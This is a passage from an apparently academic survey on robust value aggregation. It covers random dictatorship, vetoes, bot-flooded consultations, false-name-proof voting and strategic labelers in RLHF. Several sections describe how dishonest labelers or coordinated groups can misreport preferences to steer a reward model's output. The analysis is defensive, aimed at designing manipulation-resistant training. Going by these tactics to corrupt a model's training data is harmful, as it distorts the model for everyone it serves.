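A designer could also reduce the damage by letting sources strike out options before the draw. *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) examines what a source can guarantee itself if all the others work against it. With three sources and six options, each source can strike out one option before the rule picks at random from those left. Two hostile sources can hurt the third most by striking out its two best options. The third source strikes out its worst option, so it gets its second-, third-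 or fourth-worst option with equal probability.

Under a plain random draw among three sources, two hostile sources can both name the third's worst option, which then wins two thirds of the time. Bogomolnaia and colleagues improve on this with a rule for when exactly two sources agree. It picks with equal probability among the option they share, the third source's option, and some other option. This keeps two colluding sources from doubling the chance of one bad outcome, but it also limits two honest sources that agree in the same way.

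The table shows the expected scores that these guarantees imply for a source facing two hostile ones. In the first case, the source gives its favorite option 1, its worst 0 and the other four 0.9. In the second, it gives its favorite 1 and every other option 0.

| Rule | One option is a disaster | Only the favorite is any good |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Improved draw | 0.63 | 0.33 |
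| One veto each, then a random pick | 0.90 | 0 |
| Blind pick | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Vetoes let a source block its worst option, but they also let other sources block its best ones. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore recommend vetoes for lasting choices, such as an expensive infrastructure project or an appointment for life, and prefer random dictatorship for dividing time between activities.

The charity has too many sources to give each one a veto. One source that favors A could strike out B, one that favors B could strike out A, the hostile source could strike out C, and any honest source could strike out H, leaving no options. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many sources as options, the best guarantee that treats all sources and all options alike comes from picking an option uniformly at random. This standard is very cautious for the charity, since it assumes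 that nine of the ten sources are hostile to the tenth.

If a veto requires several sources to agree, the hostile source cannot veto a policy alone. Suppose the charity removes any policy that at least six of the ten sources reject, then draws a source to choose among the rest. If the nine honest sources reject only H, the worst the hostile source can do when drawn is pick B. The honest sources' average is then 0.650, close to the 0.654 they would get without a hostile source.

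But the veto lets the hostile source trade its vote, provided that the parties can trust each other to keep the bargain. The five sources that favor A are one vote short of removing B, and the hostile source can offer them that vote if they agree not to reject H. With B gone, the four sources that favor it choose C when drawn, so A wins 50 percent of the time, C 40 percent and H 10 percent. A source that favors A then expects 0.84, compared with at most 0.72 if it refuses the deal, while a source that favors B drops to 0.49.

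The designer can avoid this problem by fixing a list of permitted options before seeing any reports. The random draw remains strategyproof because no report can change the list. The expected harm becomes the hostile share times the damage from the worst listed option a hostile source would choose. This is a strong protection when the designer can recognize disasters in advance, but it does little against a harmful option that looks harmless. It also gives whoever writes the list power over every source.

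### Advisers who share a goal

The draw has a different justification when sources are advisers who all want the same result but may be mistaken. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, consider a decision-maker who receives yes-or-no recommendations from equally reliable advisers. The decision-maker knows how often each adviser is right but not how their errors are related, and an adversary chooses that relationship. With enough advisers, following one at random is the best rule by each of three standards:

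- the lowest chance of being right that any pattern of errors can produce
- the largest shortfall compared with someone who knows the pattern
- the ratio between the two chances of being right.

Suppose there are 101 advisers, each right 60 percent of the time. An adversary can arrange their errors so that exactly 50 are right in 79 percent of cases and all 101 are right in the rest. Each adviser is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 21 percent of the time. A randomly chosen adviser is right 60 percent of the time however the errors are arranged, because the result depends only on how often each adviser is right. No rule can guarantee more than 60 percent, since all the advisers might make the same mistakes.

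Someone who knew the pattern could be right every time by following the smaller side whenever the vote splits 51 to 50. The decision-maker doesn't know the pattern, and a rule designed for one pattern can fail under another. An earlier version, *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (2023), notes that an adviser who knows the draw will decide also has no reason to misstate which action looks better.

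Several assumptions favor the draw here. The advisers share a goal and are equally reliable, and the adversary can coordinate their errors without making any adviser less accurate. If their errors were independent, the majority of the same 101 advisers would be right about 98 percent of the time, so the draw would be much less accurate than the majority. The result also requires enough advisers, because with only two, a more complicated rule can have the smallest shortfall. A hostile adviser can be wrong every time, which violates the assumption about accuracy.

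*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) considers up to k adversarial advisers who can say anything, know the correct answer, see the honest advisers' reports, and work together. If k is a small enough share of the total, the best rule for choosing an answer removes k reports for each answer, then follows one of the remaining reports at random. With k = 3 and three possible answers that have 10, 5 and 2 supporters, this leaves 7, 2 and 0 reports, so the first answer wins with probability 7/9 and the second with probability 2/9.

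If ten of 100 advisers are hostile and each honest adviser is right 90 percent of the time, then on average 81 honest advisers are right and nine are wrong. The hostile advisers add ten more wrong reports, so a plain random draw is right 81 percent of the time. Removing ten right and ten wrong reports leaves 71 right and nine wrong, which raises the figure to about 89 percent.

The designer needs a reasonably good estimate of k, and the method fails if too many advisers are hostile. Guo and Kong show that when the hostile share exceeds a certain limit, the best rule is to ignore every report and always give the same answer. The limit is lower when honest advisers are less reliable. If they are right 60 percent of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the limit is one sixth.

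They also tested the rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures to say whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. They then added hostile classifiers that always contradicted the majority of the honest ones. Majority voting and the draw after removal were both right about 96 percent of the time. The plain draw did poorly and got worse as the number of hostile classifiers grew. Majority voting did well because the honest classifiers were accurate and no adversary controlled how their errors overlapped, so the worst case that justifies the plain draw did not arise.

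The charity could apply the same removal to its sources' favorites. A has five first places, B has four and H has one. Removing one from each leaves four, three and none, so A wins with probability 4/7, B with probability 3/7, and H never. The honest sources' average rises from 0.589 to 0.656. If there were two hostile sources, H would still have a one in eight chance of winning, compared with two in eleven under the plain draw.

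However, like Krum, this method treats an honest source with a rare favorite much like an attacker. That source then has a reason to name a more popular option, so the rule is no longer strategyproof.

### Fake and duplicated sources

All these calculations take the number of sources as given. If an attacker adds s fake sources to n real ones, the fakes hold a share of

s/(n + s)

of an equal draw, and the same share of the weight in an equal average. Among 1,000 real sources, 111 fakes hold 10 percent, 1,000 hold half, and 9,000 hold 90 percent.

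Under random dictatorship, fake sources always gain some influence, as real hostile sources do, though each fake adds a little less than the one before. Under bounded averaging, fakes may have no effect until there are enough of them to change the winner.

Honest sources also have a reason to register twice under the draw. If one source that favors A adds a second account, A's chance rises from 5/10 to 6/11, and that source's expected utility rises from 0.62 to about 0.65. Hylland's theorem still holds, because it covers a fixed set of sources with fixed drawing probabilities. If anyone can register, people can change those probabilities in an equal draw by creating accounts.

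In the UK consultation on smoking and vaping, bots far outnumbered people. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department flagged 90,835 responses, leaving 27,921 from genuine respondents. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who documented the case, could not find out who sent the flagged responses.

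Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, reports that 79.6 percent of the valid responses supported the plans to restrict disposable vapes. If that figure applied to all 27,921 genuine respondents, about 22,200 would have been in favor and 5,700 against. Assuming that the bots all opposed the plans, the two rules would have responded as follows:

| Bots | Chance that a random draw supports the plans | Majority |
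|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | In favor |
| 10,000 | 59% | In favor |
| 16,000 | 51% | In favor |
| 17,000 | 49% | Against |
| 90,835 | 19% | Against |

A majority vote, which gives the same result as averaging when there are only two options, would still have supported the ban with about 16,500 bots opposing it, while each bot would have lowered the random draw's chance of picking a supporter. With the actual number of bots, the majority vote would have rejected the ban, and the draw would have had a 19 percent chance of picking a supporter. Neither result would have been acceptable. The ban went ahead because the department excluded the flagged responses.

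The exclusion depended on the department's own classification, which Maani and Gilmore could not verify. These bots were also easy to recognize by what they left out. A more careful attacker could use a language model to answer every question and write varied comments. A filter strict enough to catch those responses would probably exclude some real people too.

### Voting rules that resist copies

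A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by casting extra votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identifies every such rule that also treats all options alike and never makes a voter worse off for taking part. Each one is a mixture of two procedures. The first picks an option at random, ignoring the votes. The second draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, or flips a coin if they disagree.

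Under the second procedure, H never wins when the charity's nine honest sources vote alone, because all nine prefer A, B and C to it. Those three policies each win a third of the time. Once the hostile source joins, each policy in every pair has at least one source that prefers it, so the rule always flips a coin and each policy wins a quarter of the time. The hostile source's single vote raises H's chance from zero to 25 percent, which is two and a half times its chance under the random draw, and extra accounts would not raise it further.

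Conitzer's definition covers extra votes of any kind. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider only exact copies of a voter's ballot, and find that this weaker requirement is still very restrictive. If copying a ballot never helps its owner, and taking part never hurts, then adding a copy can't change the result. The result therefore depends on which ballots were cast, but not on how many people cast each one. Suppose some voters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A. Swapping the names of the two options leaves the same two kinds of ballot, so a rule that doesn't use chance must pick the same winner as before. If the rule treats the options alike, swapping the names must also switch the winner, which is a contradiction.

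Some rules for deciding separate yes-or-no questions avoid the problem, if a source's preferred answer to one question never depends on the answers to the others. One such rule adopts a proposal if at least one source supports it, and another adopts it only if every source does. Adding copies of a source doesn't change the result under either rule. But a single hostile source can pass any proposal under the first rule and block any proposal under the second.

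Making extra votes expensive allows a much better rule. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, study two options in a setting where each person gains 1 if their favorite wins and pays c for every vote after the first. If both options have some support, their rule gives the leader a probability of

1/2 + c × (the leader's margin in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65 percent chance, a lead of two gives 80 percent, and a lead of four makes victory certain. One more vote raises an option's chance by at most c, so it never repays its cost. Close results become rare as the group grows, and the rule then almost always picks the majority's favorite. Without the cost, the best false-name-proof rule would flip a coin even if the vote were 100 to 1.

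This protection fails if supporters share the cost. If ten people split the price of one fake vote, each pays a tenth of it, but all ten benefit. A rule that also resists such groups must respond much less to the vote count. Wagman and Conitzer calculate that with c = 0.1 and support for each option between one third and two thirds, such a rule contradicts the majority at least 40 percent of the time when there are very many voters.

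In a random draw among 1,000 sources, one extra account raises its owner's chance of deciding by about 0.1 percentage points, so it isn't worth buying even if it costs only 1 percent of what the owner stands to gain. But if 500 of the sources share a favorite, one more account raises that favorite's chance of winning by about 0.05 percentage points. Together, the 500 gain as much as 500 × 0.05 = 25 percent of what one owner stands to gain, which is 25 times the cost.

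The fee or effort required to create an account also has to be large compared with what the attacker has at stake. A small fee or a puzzle that takes a minute may deter an ordinary participant, but not a company that expects to earn millions from the decision. Identity checks work better when they make a second account nearly impossible to get. Alternatively, the designer can give each known group a fixed probability, such as one tenth to each pantry, so that new accounts only divide the group's existing share.

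### Near-copies and the power to decide who counts

Counting identical reports only once, to guard against duplicates, would leave the charity's nine honest sources with only two reports between them. The hostile source could then register a second account and submit the same report with one of the lower scores changed from 0 to 0.01, so that both reports count. H would have half of the draw, since two of the four distinct reports would name it. Under averaging, H would win with a total of 2, against about 1.7 for C. When every source counts separately, the hostile side needs eight accounts to win under averaging.

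If the designer merges similar reports as well as identical ones, an attacker can make the copies different enough to avoid merging while still ranking H first. Honest sources that agree have no reason to do this. The designer can't tell from the reports alone whether five similar ones come from five people or one, and so needs evidence about the sources themselves.

Someone still has the power to decide who counts. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) divides the design of a system that aggregates society's values into three choices: who has *standing* as a member of society, how to measure their values, and how to combine them. People can manipulate each one. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, limit the available answers, or draw group boundaries that favor one side, as politicians do with electoral districts.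 Outsiders can hack the system or deceive its designers.

Settling these choices by vote would be circular, because the designer must first decide who may vote. Baum also points out that several answers may be ethically defensible, such as including everyone now alive or everyone who meets some moral standard. A designer can work out which one leads to the result they want, then defend it on principle.

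Attackers can also change who exists to be counted. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's population, and the system adopts the rival's values. If AI systems gain standing, their owners could win by copying software onto new hardware. Identical copies would share weaknesses, so a single cyberattack could change the values of all of them.

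Neither rule protects against the removal of rival sources. Suppose someone removes the four charity sources that favor B. H's chance under the draw rises from 1/10 to 1/6. Averaging still rejects H, but it now picks A instead of C because the only sources that objected to A, scoring it at 0.3, are gone. A designer could reduce the reward for removing rivals by fixing the list of sources in advance and continuing to count the last report of any source that disappears, but this would protect only the sources on the original list. Baum argues that past genocide already reduces the weight of Indigenous peoples' values in any such system.

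Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include ethics teaching and campaigns for women's suffrage, so a designer can't simply forbid every attempt to change the outcome. Baum suggests judging an attempt by existing collective decisions such as laws, by whether it improves the choice of who counts and how, or by an independent ethical theory. These standards can conflict. Laws and most ethical theories would condemn killing an opponent, but if only living adults have standing, a test for miscounting alone would not, because the killing doesn't miscount anyone. Baum therefore concludes that designers need a standard for judging manipulation that doesn't come from the aggregated values.

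## Strategic labelers in AI training on human feedback

In RLHF, the value sources are labelers, who report their preferences by choosing between two answers. A labeler who wants to steer the model can choose falsely or choose more consistently than an honest labeler would, but can't inflate a score because labelers don't give scores. The effect depends largely on whether the model always gives the answer with the highest learned score or varies its answers in line with the labels.

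### Exaggerating without giving a score

Researchers usually describe labelers' choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If a labeler values one answer at r and another at s, the model predicts that they will choose the one worth r with probability

1 / (1 + exp(s − r)).

If a labeler values two responses equally, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The chance of choosing the higher-valued response rises to 73 percent when the gap in value is 1 and 95 percent when it is 3. Training uses the same formula to estimate the gap from the labeler's choices, so it infers a larger gap when the labeler chooses more consistently. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference just by expressing it every time.

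*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies k labelers who each compare n pairs of answers that the designer picked. Each labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. A dishonest labeler chooses as if they had different weights, within a limit on the weights' overall size. The paper shows that one dishonest labeler can ruin a method that estimates everyone's weights and then maximizes total welfare.

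The table adapts its worst case to ten labelers and a limit of 9. Nine labelers care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about humor, each with a weight of 1. All ten give semicolons a weight of 0.

| | Accuracy | Humor | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

If everyone is honest, A wins with a total of about 9, against 0.01 for B. The tenth labeler can instead choose as if they cared only about semicolons, with a weight of 9. B's total then rises to 8.9996, just above A's 8.9991. B wins, so the tenth labeler gains 0.01 by lying, while the true total welfare falls from about 9 to 0.01.

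This attack relies on a limit loose enough to let the liar's weight be nine times as large as anyone else's. If everyone's weights had to have the same overall size, as in the model of Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, A would beat B by about 9 to 1.

Smaller lies can still benefit a labeler. Suppose answer A has 0.5 units each of accuracy and humor, while B has 0.75 units of accuracy and no humor. One labeler values only accuracy and another only humor, each with a weight of 1. If both report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the labeler who values accuracy pretends to dislike humor, with a weight of −1, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The liar gets 0.75 units of accuracy instead of 0.5.

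### The cost of removing every reason to lie

The paper also shows that any strategyproof method with k labelers can yield as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, no matter how many comparisons it has. The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each option becomes an answer with its own feature. A labeler values their favorite at 1, their second choice just below 1, and everything else near 0.

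The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only two cases for methods that don't use chance. If one labeler always decides, that labeler's favorite may be worthless to everyone else, while the same labeler's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The total value is then about 1 when almost k was possible. If only two answers can ever win, every labeler may value both at almost nothing.

Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows more, namely mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. The paper's appendix covers methods that use chance, but it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. It therefore omits, for example, a method that picks one labeler at random and flips a coin between their top two answers. This method is strategyproof because replacing either answer with a worse one can only hurt the labeler. In the appendix's test case, where all labelers have different favorites but share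 a second choice worth almost 1, the coin-flip method achieves about half of the best total, well above 1/k.

For methods that use only rankings, the limit still holds if every labeler ranks the shared answer further down. Suppose ten labelers each value 99 answers of their own at almost 1, a shared answer just below those, and everything else near 0. As in Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's example with 1,001 options, a strategyproof rule that treats all answers alike can then give the shared answer at most about a 1 in 100 chance. The expected total value is at most about 1.1 out of a possible 10, and this bound falls toward 1 as the labelers' lists of their own answers get longer.

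The equal random draw meets this limit. When scores run from 0 to 1, whoever is drawn gets a score of 1, and the best total is at most k, so the draw always achieves at least 1/k of the best total. No strategyproof method that uses only rankings can guarantee a larger share for every possible number of answers.

Comparisons also carry information about how strongly labelers feel, and Gibbard's theorem doesn't cover methods that use this information. The theorem requires that lying never helps a labeler under any scores that fit their ranking, but the appendix gives each ranking only one set of scores. The appendix's argument therefore does not establish the 1/k limit for methods that use both chance and strength of preference.

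### A median of estimated preferences

To do better, the paper adds the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box, or *hyperrectangle*. For example, the model could combine any achievable level of accuracy with any achievable level of humor.

Under this assumption, the paper proposes an algorithm called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. For each labeler, the algorithm finds the weights that best explain their choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and puts a margin of error around them. It then takes the median weight on each feature across labelers. The margins of error allow many possible medians, so the algorithm picks the behavior with the best worst-case result across them.

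In a box, only the sign of each median matters when the estimates are exact. If the median weight on humor is positive, the model should be as funny as possible, and if it is negative, as serious as possible. The algorithm therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A labeler who likes humor can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because their weight is already positive.

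Estimation errors leave some reason to lie. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler gains at most

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features. The factor κ is larger when the labeler's comparisons are uninformative about some behavior the model could adopt. Labelers can't change κ, since the designer picks the pairs. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler cuts the limit roughly in half.

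If labelers are honest, the algorithm's average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k × c × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

again up to constant factors, where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best behavior. The term on the left comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The term on the right comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To keep it from rising when the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must supply about four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

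The left-hand term shrinks reliably only if the median and average weights in the population are the same, as they are when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give humor a weight of −0.1 and 40 percent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so humor raises total welfare. But the median stays at −0.1 however many labelers join, so the algorithm would remove the humor.

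The box assumption is also demanding, since a real answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. Without it, the median loses its protection even when the estimates are exact. Suppose three labelers choose between the same two answers as before, where A has 0.5 units each of accuracy and humor and B has 0.75 of accuracy alone:

| Labeler | Weight on accuracy | Weight on humor |
|---|---|---|
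| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45, so A wins. Labeler 1 prefers B, valuing it at 0.75 and A at 0.7. If Labeler 1 claims not to care about humor, the median weight on humor falls to 0 and B wins.

### Proportional influence as a weaker goal

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits how much power a group can have, without trying to remove every reason to lie. Under *population-proportional alignment*, one of its two requirements, an option's chance of being chosen must be at least some positive fraction α of the share of labelers who rank it first. If 20 percent of labelers rank an answer first and α is 0.5, the model must give that answer at least 10 percent of the time.

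*Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group of labelers with the same favorite can achieve by misreporting together. If the group is a fraction w of all labelers, the chance that its favorite is chosen must not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. The group can therefore guarantee that its favorite is chosen only if it includes every labeler.

Random dictatorship meets both requirements in their strongest form, with α = 1, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0. An option's chance of being chosen equals the share of labelers who rank it first, so a group that misreports can only lower its favorite's chance.

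RLHF in its simplest form meets neither. It fits one reward to each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, then trains the language model to give the answer with the highest reward. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, then at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against the others have the same total as its observed win rates. A higher reward means higher predicted win rates, so the answer with the highest observed total gets the highest reward. This total is the answer's average Borda score, so RLHF picks the Borda winner.

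In the charity example, A has the highest Borda score, 21 against 19 for C, so RLHF would pick A. If three of the four sources that favor B falsely ranked A below H, A's score would drop to 18 and C would win. This lie happens to produce the compromise, but the same tactic can also help a group impose its favorite. In an example from Kim and colleagues, three groups of labelers rank three answers, here called brief, detailed and joking:

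| Share of labelers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30% | brief, detailed, joking |
| 45% | detailed, brief, joking |
| 25% | joking, brief, detailed |

The brief answer wins with an average Borda score of 1.3, against 1.2 for the detailed one and 0.5 for the joking one. If the 45 percent group falsely ranks the brief answer last, that answer's score falls to 0.85 and the joking answer's rises to 0.95. The detailed answer is then certain to win, although fewer than half of the labelers rank it first.

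*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which trains a model to follow a maximal lottery, also fails both requirements. Suppose three groups favor P, Q and R, with shares of 34.3, 32.3 and 33.3 percent, and each group is evenly split between the other two answers. Narrow majorities prefer P to Q and P to R, so the model always gives P. If all of R's supporters claim to prefer Q to P, the majorities form a cycle and the probability that the model gives R rises from zero to 94 percent.

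Kim and colleagues object that RLHF and Nash learning violate proportionality, because when opinion is almost evenly split between two answers, both methods always give the slightly more popular one. Not everyone would count this as a defect, since with only two options and normalized scores, always choosing the majority's favorite maximizes welfare and gives nobody a reason to lie. Proportionality matters most to a designer who values minority influence for its own sake.

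### What pooled comparisons leave out

A designer who has only pooled comparisons can't implement random dictatorship exactly, because the data don't show how many labelers rank each answer first. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce identical data. In the first, a third of labelers rank the answers P-Q-R, a third Q-P-R and a third R-P-Q. In the second, two thirds rank them P-Q-R and one third R-Q-P. In both, two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer P to R, and two thirds prefer Q to R. Random dictatorship would pick Q a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. The designer can avoid this problem by keeping each labeler's comparisons separate or by asking labelers for their favorites.

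Their substitute compares each answer i with every rival and sets uᵢ to the smallest share of labelers who prefer i in any of these comparisons. A labeler who ranks i first prefers it to every rival, so the share who rank it first is at most uᵢ. The rule picks each answer with probability proportional to its uᵢ. For P, Q and R, the values are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the rule picks P half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

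The rule gives each answer at least 1/(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) of its proportional share, which is 75 percent here. With m answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/m of that share. If every pair is tied, such a method has no basis for distinguishing the answers, even though half of the labelers may rank the same one first.

In the charity example, the substitute picks A with probability 40 percent, B and C with 27 percent each, and H with 7 percent. The honest sources average 0.665, compared with 0.589 under the random draw, because C now has a chance. The hostile source can't raise H's chance by ranking the other policies differently.

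However, the general guarantee against manipulation is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w can raise its favorite's chance of winning to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 60 percent for a 20 percent group. They also count only the favorite's chance, but a group may care about the other options too. For example, the five charity sources that favor A could raise A's chance to 50 percent by ranking C below B, but their expected utility would drop from 0.71 to 0.67 because C would win less often.

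A parameter β lets the designer favor answers with broader support by making each probability proportional to u × exp(βu). When β is very large, the substitute always selects the answer with the best worst-case result, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, using 100,000 sampled comparisons in each of 50 runs. RLHF's choice beat a randomly picked movie 78 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for Nash learning and 60 percent for the substitute with β = 0. The substitute gave every movie at least 49 percent of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave some movies nothing.

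In simulations where one group manipulated the process, its favorite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the substitute with β = 1. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their rule with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The test on colors used 1,000 simulated labelers and ten possible answers. The other tests used two simulated groups, split 80–20, that disagreed about how expert or how friendly answers should be.

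| Test | Win rate over the original model, substitute (β = 0) | Win rate, DPO | Lowest fraction of a proportional share, substitute | Lowest fraction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite color | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Friendliness | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The substitute was more proportional in every test, but only slightly for expertise. Even on the simple question about colors, one color received only about 9 percent of its proportional share. In the expertise and friendliness tests, a second AI model judged which group each answer suited, which added noise. The language-model tests did not include manipulation.

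### One vote on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that faces many queries, each with two answers. For each query, they subtract the second answer's features from the first's and multiply the difference by the model's probability of choosing the first answer, minus 1/2. The average of these products over all queries is the model's impact vector. A person's welfare is the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. A welfare of zero means the person does no better than if the model chose answers by coin flip.

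Suppose the model faces one query, and one answer has one more unit of detail than the other. If the model gives the detailed answer 80 percent of the time, its impact on detail is 0.3. Someone with a weight of 2 on detail gets a welfare of 0.6, and someone with a weight of −1 gets −0.3.

Because welfare adds up across queries, the designer can hold a separate vote on each one. The system infers from each person's report which answer they would choose, then uses these choices to set the probability of each answer. It can use any rule under which extra support never makes an answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. Every such system is strategyproof because preferences in this model are separable.

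Majority voting on each query fits this description, and so does the random draw, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. Majority voting isn't ruled out here by Hylland's theorem, because the theorem assumes that sources may have any preferences over complete outcomes. In this model, sources can't care about combinations of answers, such as whether the system's advice is consistent across queries.

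Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model is usually enough to implement a random dictatorship on this scale, without a separate model for every person. Each impact inside the set of possible impacts corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's weights on the features, so the designer can average everyone's ideal impacts and compute the weights that produce that average. The resulting model varies its answers and gives every person the same expected welfare as the random draw. If the average lies on the edge of the set, as when everyone agrees on every query, a single model can come as close to it as the designer likes but can't reach it exactly.

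### Random answers and top-scoring answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF can have the same impact as a system that samples a labeler for each query and copies their choice. This happens when the mix of queries is the same in training and deployment and the model picks answers with its fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, this procedure is strategyproof, and if each labeler also has the same weight on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

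This result is compatible with the finding by Kim and colleagues that RLHF picks the Borda winner and is easy to manipulate. Both follow from the fact that predicted and observed win rates have the same totals in the fit. They seem to contradict each other because the two analyses use the fitted rewards differently. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, while in the other it answers at random.

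To show the difference, the table gives the probabilities of the brief, detailed and joking answers, in that order, before and after the 45 percent group falsely ranks the brief answer last. Labelers always choose the answer that their reported ranking puts higher.

| How the model answers | Honest labels | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest reward | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| At random between two answers drawn for each query | 43.3%, 40.0%, 16.7% | 28.3%, 40.0%, 31.7% |
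| At random among all three | 46.0%, 39.8%, 14.2% | 26.7%, 42.8%, 30.5% |

When the model chooses between two answers at a time, each answer wins in proportion to its Borda score, which is Barberà's strategyproof rule. The lie leaves the group's favorite at 40 percent and moves probability from the group's second choice to its last, so the group is worse off. If the model instead always gives the top-scoring answer, a small change in the scores can make the group's favorite win every time.

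Randomness alone doesn't make the method exactly strategyproof. In the bottom row, the model chooses among all three answers at once, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their rewards. The lie raises the favorite's chance of being chosen from 39.8 to 42.8 percent, which benefits labelers who care mostly about getting that answer.

Labelers who don't always choose the answer they prefer can also gain from strategic labeling, even when the model chooses between two answers at a time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a labeler always benefits from acting as if their preferences were stronger. Suppose one of ten equally weighted labelers has a utility gap of 1 between two answers. Their honest labels favor the answer they prefer 73 percent of the time, and choosing it every time raises the model's chance of giving it by 2.7 percentage points. This exaggeration never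 requires labelers to pick an answer they consider worse. If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the result is random dictatorship.

Real systems can fall between the two extremes. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models typically randomize their answers, which may be fairer on controversial questions, where any one answer leaves something out. Developers also often penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 70 percent of labels favor one of them. With a penalty weight of 1, training to maximize the reward minus the penalty makes the model give that answer 70 percent of the time. The figure rises to 84 percent with a weight of 0.5 and to 99.98 percent with a weight of 0.1. Kim and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.01 in their language-model tests. With penalties that small, a model behaves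 much more like one that always gives the top-scoring answer.

### The welfare cost on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare when there is no limit on how strong preferences can be. This doesn't contradict random dictatorship's guarantee of 1/k, which requires scores from 0 to 1. Their proof instead sets zero welfare at what coin flips would achieve.

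In a simple case, formality is worth 9 to one labeler and −1 to each of nine others, and accuracy is worth 0.5 to all ten. The formal answer is the accurate one in half of the queries, and the informal answer is the accurate one in the rest. Every labeler cares more about tone than accuracy, so each votes on tone alone. If a randomly drawn labeler's vote decides each answer, the model is accurate 10 percent of the time when the formal answer is the accurate one and 90 percent of the time when the informal answer is, which averages to 50 percent, the same as flipping a coin. The labelers' gains and losses from tone cancel out, so their total gain over coin flipping is zero. Always giving the accurate answer would gain each labeler 0.25 over coin flipping, for a total of 2.5.

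Preferences in four real datasets were less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights from their choices, then compared a random draw that gave each person an equal chance with the behavior that maximizes total welfare. The groups ranged from 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue to 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, who had compared answers from language models.

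| Dataset | Welfare lost by the draw | Average gap between majority and minority | Accuracy in predicting people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

A gap of 60 points means that, on average, 80 percent of people prefer one answer and 20 percent the other. Drawing one labeler at random loses less where people agree more, since the labeler drawn is more likely to choose the same answer as the majority. The Moral Machine figure is the least certain, because the estimated weights predicted only 60 percent of people's other choices, and errors in the weights can make people appear to disagree more than they do.

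These losses show how much less welfare the draw produces than a welfare-maximizing system that receives honest reports. They don't show which rule would do better with strategic labelers. Welfare varied least from person to person under the draw when people chose consistently, although on Community Alignment the draw still left some people worse off than coin flips would.

### Welfare floors

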